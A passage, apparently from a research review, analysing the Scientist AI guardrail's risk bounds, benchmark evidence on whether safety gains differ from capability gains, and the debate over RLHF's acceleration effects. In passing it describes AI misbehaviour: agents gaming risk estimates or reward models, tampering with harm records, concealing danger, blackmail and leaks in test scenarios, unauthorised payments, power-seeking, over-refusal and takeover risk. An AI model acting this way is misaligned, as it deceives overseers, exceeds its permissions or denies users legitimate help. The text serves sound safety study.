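2. It relies on a theorem about how far the true theory can fall. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior.
3. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.
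4. It finds the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If the true theory is in the set, the true risk is no higher than this.
5. It blocks the action if that figure is above the permitted risk.

The theorem in the second step works because the true theory produced the data, so evidence can count against it only by bad luck. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by the true theory's posterior to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. Such a price has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold. So if the true theory has a prior of 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.5%, a twentieth of the prior.

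Suppose the guardrail is considering three theories, and the permitted risk is 5%:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is about 1.5%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. With α at 5%, the guardrail that uses the highest risk keeps A and B but drops C, which holds only 2% of the total probability. The highest remaining risk is 2%, so this guardrail also allows the action. But if the true theory's prior is 10%, the 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.5%. C then stays in the set, the highest risk rises to 60%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

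Realistic problems have many more theories. If the true theory is one of a thousand that start out equally likely, α must be below 0.005%. With AIXI's prior, which halves with each extra bit of a theory's length, α would have to be below about 4 × 10^−32 for a true theory 100 bits long. Many far-fetched predictions of disaster would then remain in the set.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for observations that arrive independently from an unchanging source. With enough data, the guardrail can rely on the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour also changes what it observes, so its observations don't come from an unchanging source.

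They tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent had up to 25 pulls to learn which arms paid best, but if a payout was too large, the machine exploded and the run ended. Higher rewards therefore brought more danger, as when profit conflicts with safety. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward, even when the permitted risk was fairly high. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. The simpler rule was about as cautious as this one with a small α.

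No setting in this test was both useful and backed by a strong guarantee. The test deliberately put reward and safety in severe conflict, so the guardrail might block less in ordinary tasks. Still, Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could show the system which actions are harmless. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate, as chatbots learn to exploit errors in a reward model.

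One advantage of a small α is that it can help the guardrail prevent tampering with records of harm. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records, so the data can't settle which is right, but a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

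### Would training produce an honest predictor?

The bound assumes that the system reports its probabilities honestly. The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals danger. To let a harmful plan through, such a predictor would have to underestimate the harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. They prove that

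probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort randomly initialized predictors into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in every group, and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability would be no more than one in a million. Comparing predictors with similar scores is important because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks.

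Those figures are only illustrative, and the paper does not measure R or C. The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the reasons for expecting both numbers to be small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the disasters they consider require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. This is plausible, but there could still be an accidental link between what training favours and what is dangerous. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal through an accidental link of this kind. It learned from rewards for its actions, which the new design rules out, but a fixed dataset can also contain misleading patterns.

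Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, questions designed to mislead the predictor, or several predictors that interact. They give requirements for labelling the training text but no finished method. They also admit that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, although they think a hidden goal would still have to show up as a pattern of inaccurate forecasts.

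The 2026 argument also guarantees less about the real world than the 2024 bound does. It defines a dangerous predictor by the harm that an ideal Bayesian would expect from the available data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect predictor will miss it. The new guardrail also uses the system's overall estimate of the risk, perhaps with a safety margin, instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the example with three theories, it would put the risk at about 1.5%, even if C were true and the real risk were 60%. Using the overall estimate should make the guardrail much less likely to block everything, but it gives up the stronger guarantee.

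### What LawZero has built

LawZero has so far published mainly theory. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

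LawZero's first product will be a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini. Its staff told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that they hoped to work with AI companies, including Cohere, and might eventually offer a complete alternative to today's chatbots. Nobody can test whether the predictor is as accurate as an ordinary language model, or how often its guardrail would block harmless actions, until there is a working system.

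### From predictor to agent

LawZero says the 2026 argument shows that accuracy and safety don't trade off. That may be true of the predictor's honesty, but an accurate predictor is also useful to people with harmful aims. The 2025 paper describes how someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, feeding in the results and asking again.

Even if every answer were honest and the predictor had no goal of its own, the predictor and its user together would pursue one, so Tarsney's argument would apply to them. If the plan most likely to succeed began with collecting information, money or computing power, an honest predictor would give that plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose to limit it with guardrails, tight security around the system, and laws. A guardrail could check each step of the plan, but someone who stole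 the system could run it without the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries also favours more autonomous AI over systems that only answer questions. They cite Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. Customers will often pay more for a system that does a job than for one that gives advice about it. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this problem, and they hope countries would agree on limits more easily if they could get many of the benefits of AI without building dangerous agents.

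LawZero's plan to sell a guardrail partly avoids the problem, because companies could attach it to the agents they already have. But this is a more modest aim than replacing agents, since systems with goals would still be acting and the guardrail would only try to stop their most harmful actions. A company that found the guardrail too strict could permit more risk or switch the guardrail off for its most profitable tasks.

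*AI Safety* (2026), a paper on combining safeguards, treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software update, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and the larger system would add independent verification and operational controls. These checks could catch some hazards missing from the predictor's data.

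## Can safety gains be told apart from capability gains?

Developers often report that a new model does better than the last one on safety benchmarks. If the new model is also more capable, the better score may reflect only wider knowledge or sounder reasoning, which would have come without any safety work. Researchers use the term "differential safety progress" for improvement in safety beyond what general capability gains would have brought anyway. This is hard to measure even for calibration, which uncertainty-aware agents depend on, because one standard measure of calibration mostly tracks accuracy and another hardly does.

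### The 2024 study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large attempt to measure the overlap. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, on 12 capability tests that covered mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and similar skills.
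2. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The capability score is a weighted sum:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's distance above or below the average on one test, in standard deviations. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this single score captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests.

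The agreement between two rankings is their rank correlation. It is 100% if the order is the same, 0% if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues scored the safety benchmarks so that higher meant safer, and found a very wide spread:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgements | 82% |
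| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Writing replies that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −88% |

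Tests of two other kinds of jailbreak had correlations of −28% and −43% with general capability, and the chemical and cyber parts of WMDP had correlations of −81% and −86%. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are at least as strongly correlated with general capability as one capability test usually is with another. About half the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations with general capability.

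Asghari and colleagues used a judge's preferences to measure their tenfold reduction in labels, so the MT-Bench result is another reason to doubt that the reduction improved safety.

### Two measures of calibration

Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Models' rankings on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with their rankings on accuracy. For root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the correlation was 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

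The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Hathidara's reward for training an agent to predict its own failures was one minus this quantity. RMS calibration error is like expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages the squares and takes the square root.

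The Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Here "accuracy" means the share of right answers among those with the same stated confidence. The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy, whether or not its confidence is honest. Compare two models that each state the same confidence for every answer:

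| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 100% |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Refinement part | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |

Model B has a much better Brier score than model A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B always reports full confidence. Across real models, differences in accuracy easily outweigh differences in calibration, which explains the 95% figure. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error. They accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing two calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

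But RMS calibration error, like any pure measure of calibration, does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model C that is also right 60% of the time might state 90% confidence on half its answers and 30% on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. Its RMS calibration error is zero, the same as model A's, though only C's confidence shows which answers to check. Their Brier scores do differ, at 0.15 for C and 0.24 for A. The refinement term therefore reflects both accuracy and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so dropping it to remove accuracy removes that ability from the score too. It is better to report that ability separately, for example as an AUROC.

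RMS calibration error can also improve through capability alone. If model B learned more facts and became right 95% of the time, while still claiming certainty, its error would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 without any gain in self-knowledge. The low correlation found in the study may therefore not hold for other models or harder questions. The estimate is also imprecise, since by a rough calculation, a correlation of 20% across 26 models is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between −20% and 55%.

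No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The agent experiments are consistent with a weak link between accuracy and calibration. In Lin and colleagues' search tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than the Qwen model but had about twice the calibration error.

### What the correlations cannot show

Ren and colleagues infer that if capability gains will improve a safety property anyway, safety researchers may do better to work on something else. This is reasonable advice about priorities, but a high correlation between capability and a safety property is weak evidence that research on that property adds nothing. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, score 40, 50 and 60 for truthfulness, and a new training method raises the scores to 55, 65 and 75 without making the models more capable. The correlation is 100% before and after because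 it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect the 15-point gain, all of which is differential safety progress.

Safety research can even produce a high correlation between capability and safety. The conference version of the paper reports a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. More capable base models were somewhat less safe (a correlation of −25%), while more capable chat models were safer (55%). Chat training had apparently reversed the relationship. Someone who looked only at the chat models might conclude that capability progress was solving the problem by itself and that the research behind the training was unnecessary. In this version, Ren and colleagues call a strong correlation "a good outcome" for a meaningful safety measure and say that new safety methods should try to produce one. They also note that capability gains may improve a property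 without fully securing it.

A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark matters, since a list of random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with anything. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model labels 571 records of what AI agents did as safe or unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model labels correctly had a correlation of only 16% with its MMLU score, while balanced accuracy, which also counts the dangerous records, had a correlation of 71%. Choosing the measure with the lower correlation would mean choosing the first, even though a model could get full marks on it by calling everything safe. The benchmark's official score has the opposite flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and outscore five of the 21 real models.

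A negative correlation between safety scores and capability must be interpreted just as carefully. Safety scores on *WMDP* fall as models learn more biology and chemistry, almost by definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that an evaluator may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 only because GPT-2 could never have designed a weapon. The added danger is real, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the developers trained either model.

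Even the sign of a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can be uncertain. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark uses text adventure games to measure power-seeking and unethical behaviour. In one version of the Safetywashing paper, its three correlations with capability are −46%, −50% and −53%. In the conference version, they are 46%, 48% and 55%. Because the sizes are so similar, the two versions probably differ in which direction they count as safe, not in how the models behaved. The conference version concludes that power-seeking declines as models become more capable, while the other version's figures would suggest the reverse.

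### What newer models show

Wang and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2024 study. They measured capability as the average of two knowledge exams, first for 21 models released in 2024 and 2025 and then for a larger group that included them. They compared it with two kinds of safe behaviour:

| Safe behaviour | First group (21 models) | Larger group (40 or 41 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 8% | 34% |
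| Not blackmailing anyone or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios | −44% | −16% |

The jailbreak result is the clearest change since 2024, when all three correlations were negative. Better refusal training may explain this, since chat training had already moved some correlations in this direction. But Wang and colleagues used different jailbreaks and a different capability score, which may account for part of the change. The differences between their two groups could be due to chance.

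They also show that a small sample can easily mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did better on one safety test tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

A model's developer seems to matter more for its safety than its capability does. Among models from the same developer, capability had an average correlation of −14% with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 26% with resisting jailbreaks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer still accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how they ranked on resisting jailbreaks. These shares are rough because the data included only a few models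 from each developer.

Other comparisons of leading models agree. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of about 10% between general capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most inclined to act dangerously, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less inclined to do so than most of the models that were more capable. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for capability but ninth for safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second for capability and first for safety. One of the six tests in that safety ranking measures overconfidence on very hard academic questions. A model that always sounds sure will improve its score on that test just by getting more answers right, as model B did.

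The newest results, for models from 2026, come from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026). It tests how well models apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, and scores capability and harm avoidance separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was by far the most capable of the 15 models, but it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

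*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own initiative, though it calls this evidence preliminary. Together, the later studies do not support a general rule that capability makes models safer or less safe. The relation depends on the behaviour and on how the developer trained the model.

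### Splitting up a safety score

The Brier score is misleading because it adds two quantities a supervisor would want to know separately. Many safety scores have the same fault, and researchers have begun to split them into their components.

Truthfulness combines knowing the facts with being willing to state them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured the two separately in 27 models. Training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy, but −60% with honesty under pressure to state a falsehood. The high figure for TruthfulQA in 2024 probably reflects accuracy, and is weak evidence about whether more capable models lie less.

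Harmlessness combines choosing well with failing to act at all. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, took 700 risky moments from real use of phone apps and had eight AI agents choose the next step. For example, an agent trying to download a song reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. It can ask the user (safe), pay without asking (unsafe), or tap somewhere irrelevant. Three of the agents did as follows:

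| | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Score on ordinary phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 62.9 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 52.8 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 26.7 |

If harmlessness means only the absence of an unsafe action, AutoGLM scores slightly higher than Gemini, at 90.5% against 89.6%. But AutoGLM avoided harm mostly because it could not operate the phone, and a more skilful version might start paying for subscriptions. Across the eight agents, ability on ordinary phone tasks had a 91% correlation with taking any relevant action at the risky moment, but only a 24% correlation with choosing the safe option among relevant actions. Eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, but the gap between the two is large.

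Refusing harmful requests can also conflict with answering harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with the statistics that examiners use to design school tests. A single "safety" score explained 47% of the variation between models, while three scores explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing, which was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering innocent requests that look harmful, with correlations of around −70%. A developer could therefore raise an average safety score by making a model refuse more of everything. Because safety is at least two or three different things, a single correlation between "safety" and "capability" has no clear meaning.

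### Holding capability fixed

The most direct way to measure differential safety progress is to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying a safety method. Bonagiri and colleagues' quitting experiment took this approach, testing the same models with and without the instructions to quit. There are doubts about its grading, but a difference in capability between models cannot explain the gain in safety.

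Ren and colleagues doubt that such comparisons will remain the norm. Early image recognition research measured robustness in ways that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using those measures. Once a benchmark becomes popular, the easiest way to do well on it is often to use a better model. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks designed to remove the effect of capability, as RMS calibration error partly does.

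A second method is to compare different models of similar capability. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks (52.8 and 53.0), but Claude took the safe action 57.9% of the time and MobileAgent only 15.9%. General skill with phones does not explain that gap, but another ability might, such as a better understanding of what a payment page means. The comparison therefore depends on how well capability is measured. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their knowledge exams don't test planning or tool use.

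Both methods work only if developers publish comparable results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers rarely report leading models' results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that no standardized data exist for tracking progress in fairness, privacy and explainability.

Even a real safety gain at fixed capability doesn't guarantee that AI is becoming less dangerous overall. If a safety method cuts the share of harmful requests that a model carries out from 10% to 5%, but the next model's greater skill triples the damage from each one, the expected damage rises by half. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index of any model so far rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology. This record can never fall, and it describes the most dangerous model available rather than the typical one, but an attacker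 could choose that model.

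## Does safety research speed up dangerous capabilities?

Work that makes AI safer often makes it more useful, which attracts customers, investors and competitors. Safety researchers could therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems while trying to prevent harm from them. The longest argument about this side effect, known as a capability externality, is over RLHF, which safety researchers helped develop and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

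### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

He argued that RLHF was a necessary first step. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if someone did. One likely problem was that people would approve answers that only looked good. Once RLHF worked, researchers could study such failures in real systems. They could also build on it to try more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate a question to help a human judge.

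Christiano also thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because other developers would have adopted it eventually and imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well. In general, he expected the side effects of safety research to account for a small part of total AI progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed it up. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

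Finally, he thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against a simpler tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. But he did not think all RLHF research was worthwhile, because each project still needed an argument that it addressed an important failure.

### What ChatGPT did to the race

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

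Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved greatly since GPT-3. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at advanced AI and that a race between large companies would be hard to regulate. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

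The evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed is mixed. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and the next version with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. But *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* noted that OpenAI's earlier RLHF model performed as well as a model about 100 times larger, and predicted that people who cared only about capabilities would be interested.

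Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for aggressive replies. He thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF, though this relied on an outsider's guess. If he was right, chatbots that differ only modestly in average quality can differ greatly in how often they embarrass the company that runs them. That matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release one.

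Nobody can know how 2022 would have gone without RLHF, so all these figures are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. Still, even his critic estimates a speedup of only months. Losing those months matters if the time before dangerous AI is valuable, but the loss is much smaller than the claim that RLHF caused the race would suggest.

### Do small accelerations compound?

Three weeks later, the AI safety company Conjecture rejected Christiano's reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that a small gain can have large consequences if it comes early, because progress is roughly exponential for a time. It also warned that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the contributions would quickly add up.

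The argument about exponential growth should distinguish between discoveries that raise capability once and those that raise its growth rate. Suppose AI capability doubles every year, and a discovery makes today's systems 1% more capable. Ten years later, systems are still 1% more capable than they would have been. The absolute gap has grown about a thousandfold, but every milestone arrives only five days early. If the discovery instead makes the rate of growth 1% faster, a milestone that was ten years away arrives about five weeks early, and more distant ones arrive earlier still. A better training method on its own is closer to the first case, while drawing investors and new competitors into the field is closer to the second, so Habryka's argument about money is more worrying.

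Christiano had also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", a store of unused capability that developers would later release all at once. Conjecture replies that using up an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason in steps before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Once it became public, AI companies began to train models to reason this way. Conjecture believes the delay slowed progress considerably.

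Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety. People who find reasons to do so gain money and prestige, and any one group can go ahead without the others' consent, so there is good reason to distrust convenient arguments. But Conjecture's essay is mainly about advancing capabilities on purpose. If such a strict rule also applied to side effects, it would forbid much safety research, because almost any method that makes AI reliable also makes it easier to sell.

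### Nielsen's dilemma

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks this commercial effect is the main problem. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He argues that newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into doing terrible things. He compares alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, which made nuclear arsenals possible because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

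According to Nielsen, practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but it may also hasten a disaster that it does little to prevent. He wrote that he was "genuinely torn", and he does not conclude that the work should stop.

Nielsen (2025) makes a more general objection in *ASI existential risk*, which describes alignment as "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers, governments and the press want polite and obedient systems. But no customer pays to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, and a superintelligent system that did exactly what its user wanted could help a terrorist design a virus. A company can train its own system to refuse, but others can use the same techniques to build one that doesn't. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it took only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give far more help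 to someone making pandemic agents.

This objection would stand even if alignment research succeeded completely. The research brings forward a problem that laws and institutions will have to solve, and they may not be ready. That does not mean the research is harmful overall, because a world with many superintelligent systems that nobody could control would hardly be safer.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

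In November 2026, Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A few days later, he told Patel (2026) in an interview, *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

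This warning is consistent with his defence of RLHF, because someone can believe both that the danger is close and that RLHF brought it forward by only a few days. But if the warning is right, each day matters more.

Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't. Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view.

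The proposal targets deliberate work on capabilities, but its literal wording would also cover some uncertainty methods. For example, efficient exploration, which cut the number of labels needed for preference training by a factor of ten, improves a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and anyone who stole it could use it for any purpose.

### Hendrycks's rule

In an online exchange with Christiano in early 2023, Dan Hendrycks proposed that safety researchers should try to advance capabilities as little as possible. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and later co-wrote the study of safetywashing. He accepted that what ultimately matters is how much a project improves safety relative to capabilities. But he wanted a simple rule, which would be harder to bend, because he did not trust researchers to judge this case by case. He thought competition and the rewards for building powerful systems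 would tempt them to approve whatever they already wanted to do.

Hendrycks thought the rule would leave plenty to work on. His examples included anomaly detection, ways of seeing what happens inside a model, and most research on making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Making image classifiers resist such inputs slightly reduces their accuracy on ordinary pictures. He also divided truthfulness into accuracy, which he counted as a capability, and calibration and honesty, which he counted as safety goals.

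Christiano made two objections. The first was that unreliable AI is hard to sell. A company won't release a system that confidently states falsehoods, so making it honest or robust removes an obstacle to selling it, whether or not its test scores improve. Hendrycks replied that he was counting only general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficiency. He agreed that safer systems are more valuable commercially, but thought this sped up AI very little compared with direct work on capabilities.

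Christiano's second objection was that the rule ignores how much safety progress a project makes. He would prefer ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress to one unit of safety progress with none. If a unit of capability progress does X times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better if X is less than 9.

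Hendrycks is right that people tend to judge their own projects favorably, and researchers can try to measure his version of the externality, for example through benchmark correlations. But his version leaves out most of the commercial route, by which RLHF seems to have had its largest effect. (RLHF would still fail his test, because he counts helpfulness and following instructions as general capabilities.) Christiano's version includes that route, but then almost every useful safety method has an externality, and the only way to choose between projects is to estimate the size of each one's externality.

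Within research on uncertainty, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar situations would pass Hendrycks's rule, but efficient exploration would not, since he lists both efficiency and sequential decision-making as general capabilities. Others in the debate over RLHF made a similar distinction. One said that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would be "basically just a capabilities paper". Another thought that such work probably helped alignment a little, but that researchers should do it privately.

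Safety work is hard to separate from capability work in practice, because cautious agents and exploring agents can use the same detector of unfamiliar situations. Researchers who publish such a detector cannot control how others use it.

### A rough estimate of the cost

Christiano told Hendrycks that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The wider debate also produced a fuller calculation, with three factors:

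- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, between 1% and 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is how bad a month of faster capabilities is, compared with how good a month of safety progress is. The guess is 10.

The cost of the externality, as a share of the benefit of the research, is then:

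cost / benefit = A × B × C

If A is 10%, a month of safety research brings capabilities forward by 10% × 10%, or 1% of a month, which is about seven hours. Because an hour of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, this speedup cancels about three days, or 10%, of the month's safety progress. If A is 1%, the speedup cancels only 1% of that progress.

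The person who made this estimate thought the true figure was nearer 1% even with A at 10%, because research is only one of the things that speed AI up, along with better chips and experience with products. They also pointed out that if researchers gave up 30% of safety topics to avoid externalities, they would lose more than 30% of safety progress, since everyone would crowd into the topics that remained. On these figures, a strict rule against externalities would do more harm than good.

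Many people who worry about externalities would choose a much higher B. The table gives the cost as a share of the benefit:

| How much safety work speeds up capabilities (B) | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much as direct work | 1% | 10% |
| As much as direct work | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times as much as direct work | 100% | 1,000% |

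If safety researchers have unusually good ideas, as one participant in the exchange with Hendrycks believed, a value of ten is not absurd. Christiano replied that clever ideas have mattered less to AI progress than spending money on larger models.

Christiano thought that people concerned about safety had sped up AI almost entirely by helping to scale up language models, especially GPT-3. They did this deliberately, not as a side effect of safety research, but the scaling work was closely connected to that research. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalled that OpenAI's early work on scaling was part of the work of the safety team that Dario Amodei started there. The team thought that forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with Olah's account.

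Including such people changes the result. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 safety researchers speed up capabilities a tenth as much as direct work would, and that the other helps found a leading AI company and speeds them up as much as 100 ordinary capabilities researchers. The average B is then (99 × 0.1 + 1 × 100) / 100, or about 1.1. The harm rises from 1–10% of the benefit to 11–110%, and the founder accounts for nine-tenths of it.

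The figure of 100 is only an illustration. The founders are irrelevant to a choice between two safety projects, because neither project involves starting a company, but anyone judging whether concern about safety has made the world safer should include them, along with any good a more careful company has done.

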